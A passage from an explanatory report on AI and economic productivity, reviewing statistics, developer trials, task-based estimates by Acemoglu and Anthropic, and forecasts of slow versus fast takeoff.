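| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | BLS |
| 2013–2019 | 1.3% | CSIS |
| End of 2019 to Q3 2026 | 2.2% | The Tribune (BLS) |
| Since 2022 | 2.4% | CSIS |
| Recent years | 2.5% | San Francisco Fed |

Productivity growth is nearly twice as fast as it was from 2013 to 2019, but only about equal to its average since 1947. Growth was unusually weak in the years before the pandemic, so it could have recovered without a revolutionary technology.

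Productivity grew faster around the turn of the century than it has recently. Fortune (2016) put growth in those years at 2.8% and attributed much of it to the wide adoption of information technology. By the end of the nine-year boom, output per hour was roughly 17% higher than it would have been with 1.5% annual growth. Even at 3.3% a year, output per hour takes 21 years to double.

### Other explanations for the rise

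In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of the evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and most firms still don't use AI very intensively, or at all. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

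One older cause is the pandemic. Henry McVey of the investment firm KKR credits remote work, digitisation and machine learning for the improvement after Covid, according to Newmoney, a Greek business site relaying New York Times reporting. Restaurant chains now use cloud computing to manage their stock, for example, and doctors keep their records on computers. Machine learning is a form of AI, so McVey's explanation includes some AI, but it concerns older systems than those OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

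The tight labour market may also have helped productivity. Unemployment has stayed at or below 4.5% since October 2021. When workers are hard to find, employers have to pay more, which gives them a reason to save labour.

The end of labour hoarding could raise productivity without any new technology. During the pandemic, many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected hiring to be difficult later. Suppose a firm employs 100 people when 95 could do the work. If it later lets five go and produces as much as before, its output per worker rises by about 5%. The gain shows up in the accounts, but it happens only once and reverses an earlier loss.

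Hours worked may also be undercounted. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to BLS but omit them from state unemployment insurance records, which require names and social security numbers. BLS later uses those records to correct its employment figures, and The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) explains that the omission could bias the estimates. If the correction removes people who are actually working, measured hours will be too low and output per hour too high. This exaggerates productivity growth only if the missing workers are a rising share of the workforce, since a constant share would affect the level but not the growth rate.

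### More equipment or more efficiency

Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to separate better technology from heavier investment, but the ordinary measure also rises and falls with the business cycle, because firms use their workers and machines more intensively when demand is strong. A factory that switches from one shift to two gets more from the same machines, though the machines haven't improved. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) adjusts for workers' effort and for how many hours a week firms use their capital. The adjustment is an estimate because nobody observes effort directly.

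On this adjusted measure, TFP grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CSIS article. If both figures are right, greater efficiency accounted for almost none of that year's gain in labour productivity.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the period since 2022. It attributes the improvement so far to better tools for workers, bought during the surge of investment in AI and data centres, and finds no broad gain in efficiency. It also notes that the signals were similarly mixed at the start of the 1990s boom.

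Philip Luck of CSIS explains the same gap differently. He attributes the entire acceleration to slower growth in labour input, and finds that capital input has also grown more slowly than before. He argues that widespread use of AI should have come with faster growth in capital.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because labour productivity depends on capital per hour. If capital growth slows from 3% to 2.5% a year while growth in hours slows from 1.5% to 0.3%, growth in capital per hour rises from about 1.5% to 2.2%, even though investment has slowed. If capital earns a third of all income, this rise adds about a quarter of a percentage point to labour productivity growth.

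Building data centres can also raise average productivity before anyone uses them. The chip designers and technology companies that benefit most from this spending produce more per hour of work than average. When they account for more of the economy, average output per hour rises even if no firm becomes more efficient. That rise would result from AI spending and would not show that AI is doing work at other firms.

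### The productivity J-curve

Economists who expect a larger effect later explain its absence so far with what Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to train its staff, organise its data and redesign its work. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this but mostly miss what they create, because the firm doesn't sell it. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises when these investments begin to increase output.

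Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In the second year, five of them stop making goods to reorganise the firm's work around AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new arrangements make everyone 3% more productive.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of the reorganisation | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with the reorganisation included |
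| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10.0 million | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $10.3 million | – | $103,000 | $103,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the second year and rises by 8.4% in the third. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as output, productivity would be flat in the second year and rise by 3% in the third. The official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. TFP has the same problem. Its growth is still overstated in the third year because statisticians attribute the gain to efficiency when some of it is a return on the $500,000 that the firm invested.

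Jason Furman thinks some American companies are in the second year of this example. He divides firms into three groups, as reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Some have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most haven't adopted AI on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and have made large gains.

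If that last group produces a tenth of output and has become 20% more productive, the whole economy gains only 2%, minus whatever the first group loses. Large gains at individual firms can therefore have only a small effect on the national figures. Furman also expects productivity to rise even if AI models stop improving, because firms use only a small part of what the models can do.

The J-curve could hide a modest revival but not a takeoff. Uncounted investment, like ordinary investment, affects growth only when its amount changes from one year to the next. Hiding one percentage point of American growth in a year would take roughly $330 billion more uncounted work than the year before, which is a very large increase but perhaps conceivable during a rush to adopt AI. For actual world growth to rise from 3.1% to 18.9% while the measured rate stayed the same, uncounted work would have to increase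 by more than $15 trillion in a single year, over 20 times the planned 2026 capital spending of the four largest technology companies.

### Electricity and computers

Earlier technologies took decades to affect productivity. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Factories built for steam used one large engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts, so owners arranged the machines around the shafts. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. This often required a new building, and few owners would demolish a working factory to build one.

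Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, compared AI to electricity in a letter published by the bank (San Francisco Fed, 2026). She dates the beginnings of AI to nearly 70 years before ChatGPT. The delay is already longer than electricity's if counted from then, but less than four years if counted from ChatGPT's release.

Computers followed a similar path. Fortune (2026) recounts that firms invested heavily in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s without becoming noticeably more efficient, until a productivity boom began in the mid-1990s. The San Francisco Fed's researchers said in the magazine that a boom is difficult to recognize in real time and usually becomes obvious only in hindsight, and they did not say whether another has begun.

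These precedents make slow progress today less surprising, but they don't establish that a boom will follow. Syverson was already using the argument in Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), where he and other economists described that period's weak growth as part of a large technological transition that did not yet appear in the statistics. Weak growth continued for several more years. The recent improvement could be the growth they were waiting for, or it could be the end of labour hoarding. Because the argument allows for a delay of 20 or 40 years, it is compatible with almost any figures in the meantime.

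Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, a Slovenian opinion article, raises the same reservation about the J-curve. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who warns against applying the savings on individual tasks to the whole economy. The overall saving depends on how much of all work AI can improve, and by how much. If AI saves 20% of the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the overall saving is 1%.

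Delays this long would favour Yudkowsky's forecast, which relies partly on slow adoption. AI might spread faster than electricity, since a firm can start using a new model without replacing its building, but the firm would still have to change how its employees work.

### The dispute in 2026

The first argument for the optimistic case is that productivity has accelerated during a boom in AI investment, and output has risen while firms have hired few extra workers. In *US third-quarter productivity growth unrevised at 4.9%*, a Reuters report from January 2026, Mutikani wrote that AI spending had probably fuelled the increase. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though AI's effects aren't clear in national data. In February, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for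 Congress, included a specific productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time.

Luck tested whether productivity had improved more in the industries most exposed to AI. He used six measures of exposure and found no statistically significant relationship for any of them. The only factor that explained a significant part of the improvement was how much labour each industry had hoarded during the pandemic.

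This is better evidence than the national totals because it shows whether the gains occurred where AI should have produced them. But the lack of a significant relationship doesn't mean the effect is zero. Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If so, an industry with twice the average exposure would have gained only about one point over more than six years, which ordinary variation between industries could easily hide.

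Furman's estimate is modest for someone on the optimistic side. Output per hour has risen by roughly 15% since the end of 2019, so by his estimate AI would account for about a thirtieth of the increase.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagrees that there has been any AI miracle. He calculated that growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP fell in the data available for 2026. He also dismisses technology companies' claims that AI has allowed them to cut jobs, and says they hired too many people during the pandemic.

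Part of Mihov's case has weakened since he made it in July, when the latest figure for labour productivity growth was 0.3%, for the first quarter. BLS has since revised that figure to 0.8% and reported much faster growth in the next two quarters. His argument about 2024 and 2025 doesn't depend on those quarters, but it does depend on TFP estimates that omit the investment behind the J-curve. Disappointing TFP is what we would expect at this stage both if the J-curve is right and if AI has achieved very little.

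The two explanations make different predictions for the next few years. If labour hoarding caused the improvement, productivity growth should slow once firms have finished shedding the extra workers. If firms are investing in ways that statisticians miss, adjusted TFP should eventually accelerate, and the industries that use AI most should begin to outpace the others. So far, the evidence favours the sceptics' explanation of the improvement, but it can't rule out an AI contribution as large as Furman suggests.

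The dispute is over a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, or at most about one point. Furman expects American labour productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%. At 2.5%, output per hour would double in 28 years. He rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The United States produces a little over a quarter of world output, so an extra point of growth there would add less than 0.3 points to world growth.

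## Studies of tasks, workers and firms

National statistics show at most a small productivity gain from AI, yet some studies find that individual workers produce far more with it. The most detailed evidence is on software developers, who took up AI early and whose tools record every change they make. Researchers can follow the extra code through review, release and use, and they find much smaller gains at those later stages than in the amount of code written.

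### Trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude models in the code editor Cursor Pro.

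The developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR (2026) then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. From August 2025 it collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

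METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

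People who turn down paid work rather than do it without AI must value the tools highly. But the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, so surveys call for caution. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

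Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when participants in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

### From code to finished software

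Programmers who write code faster don't necessarily finish more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

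The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about equally active in the same calendar week a year earlier. It avoided comparing users with non-users at the same date because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

The table shows the combined effect of all three generations on each stage of the work. A commit is a saved set of related changes. In a pull request, a developer asks others to review changes and merge them into the project. A release is a numbered version ready for use.

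| Output per developer | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, a slightly tighter bottleneck than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti usually assume for the whole economy.

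The developers chose when to adopt AI, so some may have adopted it just as they started a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. They also compared the two groups' trends before adoption and found no difference. These checks make the pattern more credible, but they can't replace a randomised trial.

The gain shrinks again when measured by how much people use the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces. Since the middle of 2025, the number has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly in the Google Play Store, but it has hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, judged by downloads or ratings, has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new applications never attract even a modest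 number of users. These applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

These marketplaces don't include the software that companies write for themselves, which could be where AI helps most. Official statistics might also miss part of that gain, because they value such software at what it costs to produce. If a team writes 30% more software for the same salaries, its measured output may hardly change until the software makes the rest of the company more productive.

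### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI tools, so its results are better read as an upper bound than as typical of the industry.

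The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in the months before the announcement. The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

Some of the doubling had other causes. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change in output among co-workers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

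Two stricter methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. They give average effects since adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The true effect is uncertain, but it was probably much smaller than the doubling that the company would have seen in its own figures.

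He and colleagues found little sign that people had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The number of new features rose slightly faster than pull requests as a whole, and bug fixes rose faster still. These figures don't measure the extra code's value to customers.

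Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If the same is true elsewhere, firms that depend on old software will benefit more slowly.

Review became the bottleneck, much as Demirer and colleagues would predict. The number of pull requests across the company roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times what it had been. The company coped by having AI do much of the checking.

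| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | End of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A firm can therefore ease a human bottleneck by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, that share would not reveal unnoticed defects or code that will be expensive to maintain.

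The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Part of the increase replaced spending on Cursor, which the company stopped using. Even so, Anthropic's revenue from the company grew much faster than the company's output, which is a reason to doubt that growth in AI revenue measures growth in the useful work AI does.

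### Output at the AI companies

AI developers report larger increases than most of their customers. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what this means for research and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output under every model he tried (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

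His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. The GitHub results make that doubtful, because developers wrote far more code for each release after adopting AI. Anthropic's researchers may face fewer obstacles, because they can use a program themselves without releasing it.

To avoid counting lines of code, Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change merged into Codex, OpenAI's public repository for its coding tool. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. This method measures output rather than relying on engineers' impressions, but it depends on the models' time estimates.

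| Source | Measure | How obtained | Result with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becker and colleagues | time per task, early 2025 | developers' own estimate | 20% less |
| Becker and colleagues | time per task, early 2025 | recorded in a trial | 19% more |
| METR | time per task, returning developers | recorded in a trial | 18% less |
| METR | value of work, 2026 | workers' own estimate | 1.4 to 2 times |
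| He and colleagues | pull requests per developer | company records | 1.46 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | releases per developer | GitHub records | 1.3 times |

### From tasks to jobs

Most work isn't programming, and most jobs combine tasks that AI can do with others that it can't. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in its earlier work. A task counts even if Claude often fails at it or workers spend little of their day on it.

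Anthropic therefore also estimated how much of a worker's time goes on tasks that Claude completes successfully. Data entry workers rank near the top. Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, but one of those makes up most of the job. Microbiologists rank lower than a count of tasks would suggest, because the half of their tasks that Claude covers doesn't include the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

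The consequences for employment are harder to predict. A company could replace a data entry clerk with Claude, but a teacher who uses it to prepare a lecture still has to give the lecture. Anthropic also found that Claude tends to cover the tasks in a job that need the most education, so many jobs would require less skill if those tasks disappeared. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that workers could still earn more, because partial automation can make the remaining human tasks more valuable. That gain would last only until AI could do the whole job.

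### Adding up the savings

Economists often use Hulten's theorem to turn savings on individual tasks into an estimate for the whole economy. It says that a small efficiency gain in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the gain multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the version for AI as a product of four numbers:

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the product of four numbers: the share of tasks AI can do, the share of those worth doing with AI, labour's share of income, and the average saving per task.

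Daron Acemoglu made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. He started from a 2023 study which found that AI could affect about 20% of American job tasks, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. He then assumed that using AI would be cost-effective for about 23% of those tasks, which leaves

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of all tasks.

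Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. Dividing this by 4.6%, the affected tasks' share of GDP, gives an average saving of about 14% of the total cost of those tasks. Labour makes up only part of that cost, so the saving equals roughly a quarter of the labour cost.

GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest more. That would add at most about 0.16 percentage points to annual growth, too little to distinguish from the usual revisions to the quarterly figures.

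In November 2025, Anthropic applied the same theorem to 100,000 conversations with Claude and got a far larger result. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task had taken with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted each task by its share of American wages and assumed that tasks missing from the conversations would get no faster.

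This method implies that if every American employer adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP by an extra 1.1. That would add about 11% to TFP over the decade, about 16 times Acemoglu's upper limit.

### Where the two estimates differ

*AI Economics* attributes the entire gap to the saving per task, but a rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the gap, not all of it. Anthropic measures each gain by the natural logarithm of the speedup, so a task that takes 80% less time, or is five times as fast, counts as a gain of 1.61. If that gain is typical, Anthropic's total implies that AI speeds up about 11% of all work, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. The difference in coverage multiplies the estimate by about 2.4, and the difference in savings by nearly 7.

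| | Acemoglu | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% (implied) |
| Saving on an affected task | about a quarter of the labour (implied) | about 80% of the time |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | at most 0.66% | about 11% |

The logarithm gives large time savings more weight. Suppose a worker spends one hour of an eight-hour day on a task that AI makes five times as fast. This frees 48 minutes, or a tenth of the day, and if the worker uses that time to do a little more of everything, total output rises by 11%. Anthropic instead assumes that the worker still spends an hour on the task and gets five times as much of it done, which raises output by 22%. That makes sense only if the extra work is useful, as it might be when a lawyer reads documents but rarely is when a company prepares invoices.

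Both sets of inputs have weaknesses. Acemoglu's savings come from experiments with early AI tools, while Anthropic's are estimates made by its own product, Claude. Claude has no data on how long people spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends. People also choose which tasks to bring to it, presumably those it does well.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task times on 1,000 real programming tasks, and they tracked the actual times almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did. But Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials usually find smaller time savings. The trials it lists found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one found that AI made people slower. If the typical saving were 18%, as it was for the returning developers in METR's second trial, Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year would fall to about 0.2.

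### Anthropic's revision

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and took account of two criticisms, the first being that Claude often fails. On Anthropic's consumer website, Claude succeeded at about 70% of tasks requiring less than a high-school education and 66% of college-level tasks. Anthropic therefore scaled the saving on each task by Claude's success rate.

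The other criticism was that the slowest tasks in a job can hold back the rest. Anthropic allowed for this by adding an elasticity of substitution between the tasks within each occupation. A value of 1 reproduces its original method, and lower values make bottlenecks more severe. It ran the calculation separately for use of the consumer website and use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

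| Assumption | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
| --- | --- |
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success rates | 1.2 (consumer) or 1.0 (business) |
| Bottlenecks within jobs (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both adjustments | 0.8 (consumer) or 0.6 (business) |
| Tasks that replace each other easily (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, counting rarer tasks | about 5 |

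With both adjustments, the estimate falls by more than half. The elasticity of 0.5 is only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.25 in software, and if that applied within other jobs, the gain would be even smaller.

The last row shows a larger uncertainty. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would nearly triple the estimate. Anthropic chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement at 1.8 points does not independently confirm that result. The lower cut-off probably gives too high a figure, since a few people using Claude for a task doesn't show that everyone in the occupation could.

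Success rates could also improve as users gain experience, even without better models. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful answers. The software company's developers also gained more from AI the longer they used it. Selection may explain some of this pattern, because people who get good results have more reason to keep using the tool.

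### Why these methods can't produce explosive growth

Both calculations assume that AI makes today's tasks cheaper and that nothing else about the economy changes, so they leave out new kinds of work and any increase in the pace of research. Anthropic says its model doesn't capture AI speeding up or automating science.

The result is a one-off rise in the level of productivity, which the calculation spreads over ten years. Once everyone has adopted AI, the extra growth stops. Faster adoption would produce the same gain in fewer years. Growth could continue to accelerate only if the savings kept increasing, and the method includes nothing that would make them increase.

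An extra 1.8 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make American workers about 20% more productive after a decade, and an extra 5 points would make them about 63% more productive. Even if the 63% gain arrived within four years, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year, output would rise by only about 83%. The estimates therefore show that speeding up existing tasks with the AI of 2025 would not be enough to double output that quickly. They aren't evidence against Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling, because the method excludes the feedback from AI to research that he expected to drive it.

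Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, uses an economic model with fewer of these restrictions, in which AI can help with tasks, take them over completely or create new ones. It describes three scenarios for the United States in 2030, which differ in how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
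| --- | --- |
| Modest: AI matters about as much as the internet | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial: AI can do half of all knowledge work | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme: AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself | 32.4% higher |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, a rate that would double output in about five years. Because most of the acceleration comes late, GDP would still be less than 50% larger in 2030 than it is now. Unemployment would rise above the level of a typical recession, and wages for knowledge workers would fall by more than 10%.

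These scenarios illustrate what would follow from each set of assumptions, and Anthropic doesn't say how likely any of them is. The model also leaves out highly capable robots. At least two of the economists who reviewed it argued that it may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, which would make growth faster than in even the extreme scenario.

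## What forecasters and financial markets expect

Unlike Anthropic, some forecasters have put probabilities on AI's economic effects, including on the exact order of doublings in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff.

### Forecasts of the doublings

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts once the outcome is clear, opened a question about a month after Christiano published his essay. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) copies his definition almost word for word. Forecasting closes at the start of 2030, and the question is due to resolve at the start of 2050.

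The forecast was 57% in December 2024, April 2025 and October 2025. In April, the middle half of the answers ran from 40% to 65%. In a related question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, the Metaculus user WilliamKiely (2020) left out the one-year doubling and asked only whether output will double in four years before 2050.

| Question | Date | Forecast | Forecasters |
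| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | December 2024 | 57% | 221 |
| | October 2025 | 57% | 222 |
| Any four-year doubling before 2050 | December 2024 | 34% | 91 |
| | October 2025 | 43% | 92 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | September 2025 | 61% | 45 |

The first two forecasts contradict each other if forecasters take both questions literally. The answer to the first can be yes by 2050 only if a four-year doubling happens by then, so its forecast should be no higher than the forecast for the second. It is 14 points higher. Many forecasters are probably answering the first question assuming that a one-year doubling will happen eventually. If so, they think slow takeoff is slightly more likely than fast, which is close to Christiano's later odds.

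The forecast for any four-year doubling rose by nine points while only one new forecaster joined, so the rise may be due to a few people changing their answers. All these forecasts were made before 2026, the year AI revenue grew most.

Another question, Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), concerns the first year in which world GDP is 25% higher than in any earlier year. In January 2025, the median of 63 forecasts put that year about four years after AGI. The forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come at least two years before AGI, and a 25% chance that it would come more than 14 years after. A first year of 25% growth could occur in either a slow or a fast takeoff. If growth stayed at 25%, output would double in just over three years and takeoff would be slow, but if growth jumped to 100% the next year, takeoff would probably be fast.

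### Powerful AI with modest growth

Economists and AI experts forecast much slower growth, even when they expect AI to become very capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups about the US economy over the next 5 and 25 years: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and the general public.

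The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to consider three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slowest, AI is a capable assistant to people. In the fastest, it outperforms them at many cognitive and physical tasks. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year. When experts assumed the fastest scenario, their growth forecast rose to about 4%.

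| Forecast of US growth | Growth a year | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical long-run forecast by agencies and private forecasters | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Typical medium-run forecast by the same groups | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Survey median | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Survey experts, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% | 18 years |

In the fastest scenario, experts also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

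The experts disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. The survey's 4% and the 15% in Anthropic's extreme scenario differ for the same reason.

The median doesn't show whether a large minority expected much faster growth. It would still have been 3% if 39 of the 69 economists had forecast 3% growth and the other 30 had forecast 20%. But if the 4% figure is right, AI can outperform people at many kinds of work while growth stays far below the rate needed to double output in four years. Christiano's second premise, that AI slightly short of the most powerful kind would have almost as large an impact, would then look wrong.

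### Revenue as an anchor

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses AI companies' revenue to predict AI's abilities. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) made revenue one of three ways to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other two methods use the length of the coding tasks AI can complete and how much AI speeds up engineers. The update gives the most weight to the speed-up.

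For the revenue method, they fit a curve that relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points so far, so

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15).

Each forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading company will have when it first builds an automated coder. The curve converts that revenue into a level of capability, and the rest of the model estimates when AI will reach that level. Because revenue depends on capability rather than directly on the date, the model can allow for slower data-centre construction or for AI that speeds up its own development.

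The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would imply that revenue grows tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow soon and assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year. In October, Anthropic's revenue run rate grew at an annual pace of nearly fivefold.

Even the slower growth they assumed is well above the 3.2-fold boundary, so takeoff would be fast in the simple model.

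More importantly, this implies that AI could automate its own development while its revenue is still small compared with the world economy. If Anthropic's revenue grew sixfold a year from its October run rate of $81 billion, it would reach about $760 billion in early 2028, less than 1% of world output. Kokotajlo's various methods gave dates for an automated coder around then or a little earlier. If that AI then sped up AI research enormously, the decisive acceleration would begin while the rest of the economy was still growing at its trend rate, as Yudkowsky expected.

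Revenue is a weak basis for such a forecast. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies use to serve customers, and that it may not keep rising exponentially as AI becomes more capable. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog commented that much of the 2026 revenue came from pilot projects and from commitments that suppliers had financed. Competition could also hold revenue down while AI kept improving.

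The group's forecasts changed abruptly in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably become able to replace a company's entire research staff sometime in 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

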